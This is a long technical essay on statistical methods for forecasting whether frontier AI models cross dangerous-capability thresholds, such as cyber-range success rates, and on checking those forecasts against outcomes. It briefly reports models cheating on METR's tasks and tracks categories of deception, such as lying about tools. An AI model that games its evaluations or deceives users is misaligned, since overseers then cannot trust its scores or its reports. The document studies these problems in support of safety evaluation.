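They generated ten values of a function, with 5% noise, for x between 0 and about 0.32, then fitted polynomials to them and extrapolated. The function goes to infinity at x = 1, which no polynomial does. The sum of the first four terms of its Taylor series is 4% too low at x = 0.3, which is less than the noise, but at x = 0.9 the sum is 4.6 and the true value is 46.4.

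Connell and colleagues also averaged several polynomials, weighting each by how well it explained the data, to allow for uncertainty about the right curve. This failed too, because every polynomial in the average was wrong in the same way. The procedure worked more often on a function that falls smoothly toward zero.

The developer with the cyber range could easily face this choice. Let b be a model's average on the ordinary benchmarks, and consider two curves for its success rate on the range:

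P(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − 85)/10))

R(b) = 0.4 / (1 + exp(−(b − 72)/8.5))

P and R differ by at most 0.6 percentage points between b = 30 and b = 70, the range that contains the twenty source models. At b = 85, P gives 50%, which is the danger threshold, and R gives 33%. R never rises above 40%, so a developer who chose it would conclude that no model could reach the threshold. Distinguishing the curves at b = 70 would take more than 17,000 runs of a source model. One run of a model at b = 95 would be far more informative, because P gives 73% there and R gives 37%.

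### The discrepancy term

Statisticians handle this kind of error with a separate term. In the approach that Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in 2001 for comparing simulations with reality, a measured result is

y(x) = f(x) + δ(x) + v

where f is the simulation, δ is the discrepancy and v is noise. For a test predictor, f is the fitted curve and y is the real test result. The source models' results show only the sum of f and δ, and only at the source models. They say nothing directly about δ for a stronger model.

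Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that leaving out δ can make a user more confident in a wrong estimate. Their example is a machine whose output would equal effort times efficiency if it lost none to friction. The true output at effort x is 0.65x / (1 + x/20). A straight line fitted to efforts up to 4 gives an efficiency of about 0.57 instead of 0.65, and more measurements narrow the interval around 0.57. At an effort of 10, the line predicts 5.7, but the machine produces 4.3.

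Adding a flexible δ improves the intervals by widening them. But many combinations of f and δ fit the same measurements, so Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan needed realistic prior knowledge about δ to learn the true efficiency. An engineer may know that friction only reduces output, but nobody has comparable knowledge about how a curve of AI test results will fail at the next release. The best available evidence is how it failed at earlier releases.

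### Backtesting by release

An evaluator can collect that evidence by repeating past forecasts as if the results were still unknown.

1. Take the past releases in date order. Before each one, refit the predictor using only the models and scores available at the time. Choose the benchmarks and the form of the curve on the same basis.
2. Predict the release's result on the safety test.
3. Record the signed error, which is the true score minus the prediction. A positive error is an underestimate.
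4. Record the release's distance from the source models, such as the number of points by which its benchmark average exceeded the best of theirs.
5. Keep the releases that were stronger than everything before them, and plot their errors against distance.
6. Add an allowance for underestimates to the prediction for the new model.

In its experiment on 27 releases, BenchPress refitted the predictor this way but reported only the size of the errors. A backtest of a language-model forecaster should include only releases from after the forecaster's training cutoff.

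Suppose the developer backtests its curve and finds eight releases that were stronger than everything before them.

| Points beyond the best source model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error in points | −3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 14 |

The average underestimate is 5 points, but a straight line fitted to the errors rises by 2.2 points for each point of distance from the best source model. For a new model 10 points beyond that source model, the curve predicts 38%. If the line holds, this is about 18 points too low, and the model would score 56%, above the danger threshold. No past release was that far out, so using the line is also extrapolation, but it is more cautious than trusting the 38%.

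### How many past releases a bound needs

Only underestimates lead to false rule-outs, so the evaluator needs to bound the error only in that direction. The simplest bound comes from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that derive error ranges from past errors without assuming that those errors follow a particular distribution.

It does assume that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are n past errors and one new one, the new error then has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the largest. Adding the largest past underestimate to the prediction therefore gives an upper bound that holds with a probability of at least

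n / (n + 1)

For 95%, n must be at least 19. For 99%, it must be at least 99. Eight past releases support at most 89%.

The developer's largest past underestimate was 14 points, so the upper bound for the new model is 38% plus 14 points, or 52%. That is above the threshold, so the developer should run the range. If the prediction had been 30%, the upper bound would have been 44%, with up to a 1 in 9 chance of a score above 44%. If we take 1 in 9 as the chance of a false rule-out, skipping the test would be worthwhile only if the loss from a miss were less than nine times the cost of the test.

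Even the 89% is an average over the different sets of eight releases the developer might have had. In about one such set in twenty, the largest of the eight errors is low enough that the bound would hold for fewer than 69% of further releases.

If we assume the errors are normally distributed, the same eight errors give a 95% bound with an allowance of 16 points, but eight releases are too few to test that assumption.

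Exchangeability is also doubtful for frontier models. In the developer's table, underestimates grow with distance, so a model farther out than any before it will probably have the largest underestimate yet. If every release produced a larger underestimate than the last, the bound would fail every time. Dividing each error by its distance makes exchangeability more plausible. The largest ratio in the table is 2, which gives an allowance of 20 points at a distance of 10 and an upper bound of 58%. This works if errors grow roughly in proportion to distance, but the developer has only eight releases to judge that by.

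Testing a predictor on closely related models gives less evidence about its error than testing it on the same number of unrelated models. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra probably share much of what made them hard to predict, so they shouldn't count as two independent tests.

AISI's forecasts of cyber capability have repeatedly been too low. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the cybersecurity tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's November 2025 estimate that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the revised one.

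Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly this year and sees no sign of the acceleration slowing. Two underestimates in a row would be unremarkable if forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, but an evaluator who assumed this about the next forecast would be ignoring AISI's repeated upward revisions.

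A backtest also needs a reliable true score, and stronger models can make that harder to get. METR (2026) estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when attempts in which the model cheated were counted as failures. It was over 270 hours when they were counted as successes, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. A forecast of 20 hours would have been too high under the first rule and too low by a factor of more than 13 under the second. The evaluator has to apply the same rule to every release, or the backtest will mix changes in scoring with errors in prediction.

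### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

The closest published example of this procedure for agents is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025). Their preferred method uses a straight line to predict a frontier model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating measures how often users on the website Chatbot Arena prefer a model's answers to those of other models. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating to a benchmark score.

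They backtested this and five other methods on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. They fitted each method to earlier releases and measured its error on later frontier models. The root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, ranged from 8 to 20 points. The preferred method had an error of 9.5, and using the main factor behind models' benchmark scores instead of Elo reduced it to 8.2, but fewer frontier models had the necessary scores. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gave little evidence about longer forecasts.

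Pimpale and colleagues then predicted scores on three benchmarks for January 2026, almost a year ahead. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering, where a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple harness | Forecast with the best public harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
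| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

The higher SWE-bench forecast was fairly close. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the 87% forecast for January 2026. On Cybench, which matters more for safety, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, already above the 66% forecast. But the model had ten attempts at each task, so its score doesn't show that a forecast for a single attempt was too low.

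The harness mattered more than the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. This 29-point difference is three times their backtest error.

Pimpale and colleagues also gave 95% intervals for when agents would reach 90%. For Cybench with good harnesses, the central forecast was December 2026, and the interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029. They calculated these intervals by resampling the data and refitting 10,000 times. Every refit used the same straight line and S-shaped curve, so the intervals don't account for the possibility that those shapes are wrong. The researchers warned of this possibility themselves. Almost all their source models predated models trained to reason at length before answering, so they thought progress might be faster than forecast.

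### The cyber range that earlier models had failed

A dangerous-capability test can be much less predictable than any of these benchmarks. On AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, results jumped from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to GPT-6 Astra's successes. If AISI had also run eight models older than Sol on the range, they would very likely all have failed, and an evaluator could have applied every method in this section before Astra arrived.

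A logistic curve fitted only to failures fits best when it is zero everywhere, so it would have predicted a success rate of 0%. A Gaussian process with a mean of zero would have made the same prediction. Because the outputs never varied, its estimate of σ² would also have been zero, and its predictions would have carried no uncertainty. The backtest would have shown no error on eight releases in a row, so the allowance for underestimates would have been zero points, even though the prediction of 0% would have been too low for the next release.

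Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs, so its success rate was above 76%, with 95% confidence. Sol failed every attempt, and if it made 12, its success rate was below about 22%, with the same confidence. The true jump may therefore have been smaller than the observed one from 0% to 100%, but it was at least 54 percentage points if both bounds hold.

The size of the jump also depends on the test's limits. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours, according to Constantin. With a 24-hour limit, more than half of its successes would have counted as failures, and much of the jump would have appeared one release later, with GPT-6.2 Astra. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so a forecast for the range as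 designed would have been scored against an easier test.

Partial progress can give some warning that models are close to solving a task before any model has solved it. On The Last Ones, AISI's older 32-step range, no model had finished the attack before Claude Mythos Preview, so a predictor of complete solves would again have had only zeros as training data. But AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 steps, which showed that models were already close to completing the range.

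Mythos Preview then finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. If those three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average came from the three complete attempts. An evaluator tracking the average step count would have known that a complete attack was possible soon, but probably not that the next model would complete one.

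Results can also change quickly between checkpoints of the same model. AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

Step counts are harder to define for Zero Energy because AISI planted no route through it. A model that explores for 20 hours without breaking in may be close to success or far from it. Scores on other hacking tests could replace step counts, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on several of these tests.

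| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Sol's results show that it could already carry out some difficult attacks, which an evaluator couldn't see from the zeros on Zero Energy. They don't show how much better the next model would be. Sol solved a slightly larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Easy ones, so an evaluator couldn't have used the difficulty labels to extrapolate.

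Astra's own scores on these tests would have been better evidence, but still not enough. On the log-odds scale, its improvement over Sol ranged from 0.9 on the Medium challenges to 2.3 on the Easy ones, excluding the Elite challenges that neither model solved. If Sol's true chance of solving Zero Energy was 5%, adding those improvements gives forecasts for Astra of 11% to 36%, all below a 50% danger threshold. At 36%, the chance of eleven successes in eleven runs is about 1 in 80,000. If Sol's true chance was 10%, the highest forecast rises to 54%, but a dozen failed runs by Sol would not have been enough to tell 5% from 10%.

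## Correcting the prediction with a few runs of the frontier model

An evaluator can't know in advance how wrong a predictor will be about a model stronger than all earlier ones, but can measure the error directly by running that model on part of the test. Suppose a hacking test has 1,000 tasks and the evaluator has a predicted chance of success for each. The model attempts 50 tasks picked at random and solves 17, or 34%. The average prediction for those 50 tasks was 24%, so the predictor was 10 points too low. The average prediction for all 1,000 tasks is 20%, and adding the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 30%.

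The predictor was badly wrong, but the evaluator didn't have to rely on its accuracy. The evaluator used the predictions only to check whether the 50 sampled tasks were representative. They were slightly easier than the full set, so the raw 34% should be lowered by 4 points, to 30%.

### Why random choice removes the bias

The calculation is the augmented inverse propensity weighted (AIPW) estimator, which Zhang and colleagues tested against ten other methods. If the target runs n of the N tasks, the estimate is

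ȳ + (1 − n/N)(f̄₀ − f̄₁)

Here ȳ is the mean true score on the tasks run, f̄₁ is the mean predicted score on the same tasks, and f̄₀ is the mean predicted score on the tasks not run. In the example, f̄₀ is 19.8%, so the estimate is 34% + 0.95 × (19.8% − 24%), or 30%.

Some rearranging turns the formula into

f̄ + (ȳ − f̄₁)

where f̄ is the mean prediction over the whole test. The term in brackets is the predictor's average error on the tasks run. If the evaluator picks those tasks at random, their average error equals the average error on the whole test, give or take the luck of the draw. Adding it to the mean prediction therefore gives the true score on average, however bad the predictor is. A predictor that is 20 points too low on every task leads to exactly the same estimate as one without that fault, because the 20 points cancel.

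The correction doesn't work if the evaluator runs the 50 shortest tasks to save money. A predictor might be accurate on short tasks and 30 points too low on long ones, and the correction would then miss most of the underestimate.

The predictions also have to be independent of the results used to correct them. Zhang and colleagues fit a regression to the target's results on the same n tasks, so their estimator is consistent (its bias vanishes as n grows) but not exactly unbiased. An evaluator can avoid this bias by fitting the regression on half of the runs, correcting its predictions with the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

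The idea is older than language models. People who run simulations call a cheap quantity with a known average a *control variate*. If its average in a sample is above the known average, the sample is probably high on the costly quantity too, and they adjust for that. *Prediction-powered inference* applies the same idea to the predictions of a machine-learning model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ, which in the notation above is

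ȳ + λ(f̄₀ − f̄₁)

With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the predictor, and λ = 1 − n/N gives the AIPW formula. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the predictor is biased, so λ affects only the noise. When N is large, the best λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to true scores against predictions.

### How many runs a predictor is worth

If the true success rate is 30%, the average result on 50 random tasks has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. Let ρ be the correlation across tasks between the predictions and the target's results. With the best λ and a large N, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ²), so n runs give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) runs without the correction.

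| Correlation | Standard error | 50 runs count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 points | 50 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 points | 55 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 points | 67 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 points | 98 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 points | 139 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 points | 263 |

A correlation of 0.8 would be very useful near a danger threshold. Suppose the corrected estimate is 42% and the threshold is 50%. With 50 runs and no predictor, the standard error is 7.0 points, and the chance that the true rate is above the threshold is about 13%. With the predictor, the standard error falls to 4.2 points and the chance falls to about 3%.

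Correlations that high are probably rare for a new flagship model. The error reductions that Zhang and colleagues measured with 50 questions correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.7 for targets similar to the source models and 0.5 for stronger ones. At a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator who uses the predictor needs 17 fewer runs.

The evaluator also has to estimate the best λ from the same few runs. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, notes that the tuned estimate is guaranteed to be no worse than the plain average only in the limit of large samples. For small samples, it recommends a variant that calculates the interval by resampling the data, and fifty runs with about fifteen successes is a small sample.

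In simulations where the predictor was valid, *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) found that trusting it fully was equivalent to having 2.5 to 24 times as much data, while using prediction-powered inference was equivalent to having only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Prediction-powered inference is still usually the better choice for a safety test, because nobody can confirm beforehand that the predictor is valid for a new frontier model.

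### The twice-the-data limit

A better correction formula can't do much about this. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied using a language model to judge another model's answers and a few correct labels to remove the judge's bias. They assumed that labels and judgements are both yes or no, and that the labelled items are a random sample. They proved that no unbiased method that treats the labels and judgements as a black box can then match the precision of more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between label and judgement. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ reaches that limit when there are plenty of unlabelled items.

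They then showed that ρ² can't exceed one half if

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

where A is how often the judge agrees with the true score and b is how often the evaluated model succeeds. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. On MMLU, the factor stayed below 2 except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor still stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also note that earlier uses of prediction-powered inference in model evaluation rarely gained more than 50% in effective sample size.

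Under the theorem, a predictor can save at most half of the runs if it is right no more often than someone who always guesses "success". The theorem doesn't show that this limit holds for every surrogate weaker than its target. Its condition compares how often the predictor is right with how often the target succeeds, which is also how often the constant guess is right. For a target that succeeds less than half the time, the condition as written can't hold, but swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves the correlation unchanged. The limit then applies to predictors that are right at least half the time but no more often than someone who always guesses "failure".

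A judge weaker than the model it judges often meets the condition, because judging an answer can be about as hard as producing it. Predicting success is different, because a small model that can't solve a hacking task might still be good at recognising which tasks are hard.

Copying a small sibling's results is a cruder method, and its value depends on how far the sibling is behind the target. In the earlier example, the sibling solves 20% of the tasks and the target solves 60%, including all of the sibling's. Their results agree on 60% of tasks, so the theorem's condition just holds. The correlation is 0.41, and 50 runs of the target count as 60. If the sibling solved 45% instead, the results would agree on 85% of tasks, the condition would fail, and 50 runs would count as 110.

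High agreement alone does not show that a predictor is useful. Suppose the target solves 5% of tasks and a predictor picks 5% of tasks at random as likely successes. The two agree on about 90% of tasks and the predictor's average is exactly right, but their correlation is zero, so the predictor does not reduce the number of target runs needed.

### Letting a small model choose the tasks

So far the evaluator has picked tasks at random and used the predictor afterwards. In *active testing*, the evaluator uses a small model to choose which items to test, then weights the results to correct the bias this creates. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate the average loss of Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on text-classification tasks. An item's loss is large when the model being tested gives the correct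 answer a low probability. The ideal strategy is to pick each item with a probability proportional to its expected loss, which a small model can estimate from a few dozen examples in its prompt.

If the evaluator tests M items out of N, the m-th item gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the program picked it. Under purely random choice q is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. When an evaluator tests 50 items out of 1,000 and the first one had three times the random probability, its weight is 0.37. If it had a third of the random probability, its weight is 2.9. The weighted average of the losses is unbiased.

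Across four datasets and four versions of the target, active testing typically lowered the squared error by 32% compared with random testing. Random testing would have needed about 47% more labels to reach the same error. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked for a target ten times its size.

In the main experiments, the target answered every question first, so the method reduced the number of labels needed but not the number of target runs. Another experiment is more relevant to hacking tests, where a program checks the result and running the target is the main expense. It used the small model's loss on the known correct answers to choose which questions the 70-billion-parameter target had to answer. This beat random choice on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

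Weak surrogates gave little or no gain. Gemma 3 1B scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options, and using it to choose questions was no better than choosing at random. Llama 2 7B, which scored 42%, was generally about as good as random choice but sometimes worse. With 100 labels, using it to evaluate the 70-billion-parameter model raised the squared error by 23% to 29% compared with random choice, depending on the prompt. Gemma 3 4B, which scored 58%, lowered the error by 17% to 26% in the same cases.

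A strong surrogate can also fail if the answer key is wrong. On a set of film reviews, active testing with the 70-billion-parameter model as its own surrogate did much worse than choosing examples at random. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 examples with the highest loss and found that 75% had incorrect labels. Filtering out high-loss examples fixed the problem. A faulty scoring program in a hacking task could cause the same problem.

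Active choice helps most when successes are rare, for the same reason that sampling from a less safe variant helps with rare misbehaviour. Suppose the target can solve 20 of 1,000 tasks, all among the 100 that a small model rates most promising. The evaluator makes 50 runs, each with an even chance of coming from those 100 tasks or from the other 900. A success among the 100 gets a weight of about 0.2, and one among the 900 gets about 1.8. The standard error is under 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2 percentage points for random choice.

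If the small model is wrong and the 20 solvable tasks are spread evenly, the estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to about 2.5 points. A single success on a task from the 900 would raise the estimate by 3.6 points, and without one the estimate would probably be too low.

### Judging the error from a single run

An evaluator who uses active testing gets one estimate and needs to know how far to trust it. Berrada and colleagues estimate its error with a bootstrap. A program takes the K weighted losses, draws K of them at random with replacement, and averages the draws. It repeats this B times (they used 1,000) and calculates the variance of the averages:

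(1/(B − 1)) Σ (R_b − R̄)²

where R_b is the average from repetition b and R̄ is the mean of all B averages. Since the original estimate is unbiased, this variance is also an estimate of its mean squared error.

The method has no theoretical guarantee, because each choice of item depends on the earlier ones and the resampling ignores that. Berrada and colleagues report that their 95% intervals for the error contained the true error 88% of the time. In most experiments, coverage reached about 94% once there were at least 100 labels. Estimates were less reliable with fewer labels, as they would be for an evaluator with 50 runs of a frontier model. If none of those 50 runs succeeded, every resampled average would be zero, and the method would wrongly estimate the error as zero.

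Evaluators may also want to stop as soon as the interval falls below the danger threshold. Ordinary 95% intervals don't allow for this, because each check is another chance for the interval to be wrong. *CELEUS* combines surrogate scores with a weighted correction and calculates intervals that stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops. On three text benchmarks, it reached an interval 5 points wide with 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard method with the same guarantee. It needed 18% to 37% fewer labels than a version of itself that used neither a surrogate nor guided sampling. It still needed more than 3,000 labels on each benchmark, and the target model had to answer every question in advance.

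### Two-level emulation

All of these methods estimate an average over a fixed set of tasks. An evaluator may instead want to know how the target would do at a setting where nobody has run it, such as a larger token limit. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, faced this problem with simulations that have a slow, detailed version and a fast, simple one. One of their examples was an oil reservoir simulator. Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, writes their model for two levels as

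Z₂(x) = ρZ₁(x) + δ(x)

Z₁ is the cheap output at setting x, Z₂ is the costly output, ρ is now a scale factor instead of a correlation, and δ is the difference that remains after scaling. The model treats the cheap output and the difference as independent Gaussian processes. It also assumes that once we know the cheap output at x, cheap runs at other settings give no further information about the costly output at x.

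Suppose a small sibling and the target both attempt a 32-step network attack, and the table gives the average number of steps completed.

| Token limit | Small sibling | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 | 12 |
| 40 million | 10 | 18 |
| 160 million | 14 | Not run |

The sibling gained 4 steps between the first two limits and the target gained 6, so ρ is 1.5. The difference δ is 12 − 1.5 × 6, or 3 steps. At 160 million tokens the prediction for the target is 1.5 × 14 + 3, or 24 steps.

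Two paired settings can be fitted exactly with ρ and a constant δ, so they can't show whether δ changes with the token limit. Le Gratiet's formulas require at least three paired settings to estimate how much δ varies. If a run at 80 million tokens gave 12 steps for the sibling and 25 for the target, δ would be 7 steps at that limit instead of 3, and the predicted 24 steps at 160 million would look far too low.

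Noise makes the requirement stricter. Le Gratiet assumes that each output is exact, but an average over a few attacks has sampling error. If each of the target's averages has a standard error of 1 step, the prediction of 24 has a standard error of 2.2 steps, even if the sibling's averages are perfect and δ is constant. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the runs at each paired setting. Both models also need the same harness, network and scoring rule, or δ will include the effect of the different set-ups.

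Evaluators could take starting values for ρ and δ from earlier pairs of small and large models, which would help most when the target has few runs. But Le Gratiet found that prior information of this kind barely changes the predictions, while it can greatly change their stated uncertainty. An evaluator who borrowed a narrow range for δ from older models could therefore get a narrow and wrong interval for a new one.

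The two-level emulator thus needs stronger assumptions than the AIPW estimator does. Choosing tasks at random guarantees that AIPW corrects the average error, whatever its pattern. The emulator can predict untried settings only because it assumes that δ varies smoothly between and beyond the tried ones. If the sibling fails at every setting, Z₁ is zero throughout, and the prediction depends entirely on the target's own runs.

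### Where correction stops helping

A random sample of a test's tasks corrects the predictor only for that test, run with the same harness and token limit. The correction doesn't cover similar tasks outside the test. *CELEUS* adds a cautious margin for those, and for a test with 70 tasks that margin alone would be about 18 points either side.

Correcting the prediction can save only a few runs on small tests such as AISI's 70-task hacking test. It doesn't work on a single range such as Zero Energy, where every run attacks the same network. The predictor therefore gives every run the same forecast, and a constant forecast can't correlate with the results.

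The correction is also weakest when successes are close to zero, which is common for both new dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate for λ = 1. With n runs and a very large number of predictions, it is

((1 − θ)(1 − q₀) + θ(1 − q₁) − (θ − p)²) / n

Here θ is the true rate, p is the share of cases the predictor flags, q₁ is the share of real successes it flags, and q₀ is the share of failures it does not flag. When θ is small, nearly all of the variance comes from the first term, which is due to false alarms.

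Suppose a predictor flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, which would be impressive for a safety test. With the best λ, how much it helps depends heavily on the true success rate.

| True success rate | Correlation | 50 runs count as |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 176 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 51 |

At a true rate of 1%, using λ = 1 would be much worse than ignoring the predictor, because the 50 runs would give only as much precision as 10 runs without it. There is also a 61% chance that none of the 50 runs succeeds. In that case the estimated slope is zero, so the corrected estimate is zero too. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 6%, and the predictor does not lower it.

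The correction requires access to the target model, so it can't help a developer plan tests before training ends or help an outside researcher study an unreleased model.

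## Registering forecasts and comparing them with outcomes

The result of a real test shows how good a forecast was only if the evaluator fixed the forecast beforehand. Suppose the developer with the cyber range tried four reasonable versions of its curve, which predicted scores of 30%, 38%, 45% and 53% for the new model. The model then scores 52%. The developer could easily persuade itself that the fourth version had always been the most sensible, and record an error of 1 point. Any score from 26% to 57% would have been within 4 points of one of the four predictions.

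Choices about scoring cause the same problem. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how cheating is counted, so a forecaster who chose the counting rule afterwards could have claimed success for very different forecasts.

### What to register

A registration is a dated record that the evaluator can't change later, preferably one that somebody else holds. The developer's might look like this:

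| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of 40 attempts in which the new model takes over the network |
| Model | The exact checkpoint |
| Settings | Harness version, 24-hour limit, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Grader | Version 3 of the scoring program, with cheating counted as failure |
| Forecast | 38%, with a 90% interval of 20% to 56% for the measured score |
| Baseline | No change from the previous model's 31% |
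| Scoring rule | Absolute error, with underestimates also listed separately |
| Decision | Run the range, because 38% plus two standard deviations is above 50% |

The interval is wide because it includes both the noise in 40 attempts and the curve's error, which has a standard deviation of 8 points.

Comparing the forecast with a baseline shows whether the predictor was more accurate than assuming no change. Suppose the forecast is 38% and the no-change baseline is 31%. If the model scores 52%, the forecast is 14 points too low, but the baseline is 21 points too low, so the predictor helped. If the model scores 33%, the forecast is only 5 points off, but the baseline is closer, at 2 points off.

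The evaluator also has to keep a working copy of the method. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its forecasting system too much for the real rates to be comparable. It promised to make such checks a priority. Keeping the old graders and running them on the new traffic would avoid part of this problem.

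### Judging a developer by its predictions

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes using forecasts to judge how well a developer understands its own model. Chan calls this procedure a *prediction evaluation* and wrote the proposal for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

A regulator builds new tests of the same kind as those a developer has already run, but with more varied inputs. In a monitored setting where it can't run the model, the developer reads a detailed description of each new test and predicts whether the model will succeed. The regulator then compares the predictions with the real results. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator has reason to doubt its claims about how the model will behave in use. The regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve.

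Chan puts chance accuracy at about 50% for yes-or-no questions, but that baseline is too low if the model fails most of the tests, because a developer could beat it by always answering "no". Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. This is a better standard because the control group can also answer "no" every time.

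A regulator might penalise underestimates of a dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates. Chan warns that this would encourage developers to overestimate. For example, if a developer loses five points for a missed success and one for a false alarm, it does best by answering "yes" whenever it thinks the chance of success is above one in six. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who overestimate consistently. The regulator could instead ask for probabilities and score them with the Brier score, which rewards honest answers. It can then give missed successes more weight when it decides what to do about the model.

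Chan isn't sure that prediction evaluations are worth running. A regulator with doubts about a model could simply run more tests on it, and if nobody can predict test results well, the scores won't separate careful developers from careless ones. Failing such an evaluation is also stronger evidence of ignorance than passing is of understanding. A developer could pass by using a statistical predictor like BenchPress without knowing why the model behaves as it does, and that predictor might fail on the next model.

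### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have registered forecasts of misbehaviour and compared them with what happened after release. Their method, *deployment simulation*, runs the target model itself on stand-ins for the conversations that real users will have with it, so it does not remove the need to run that model. An evaluator whose predictor never runs the target model can check forecasts the same way, but should expect them to be less accurate.

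The method has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the model already in use. Keep each one up to a randomly chosen user message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
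5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were kinds of deception or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about tools. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates before seeing them, and applied the method to the earlier releases retrospectively.

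The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. One assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Those tests give much higher rates than ordinary use, so the researchers converted the results with a curve fitted to three earlier models. The second baseline covered only nine kinds of disallowed content.

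### How the forecasts did

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the cases that both methods covered. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the adversarial prompts' six errors were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so they predicted no change. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the adversarial prompts in 16.

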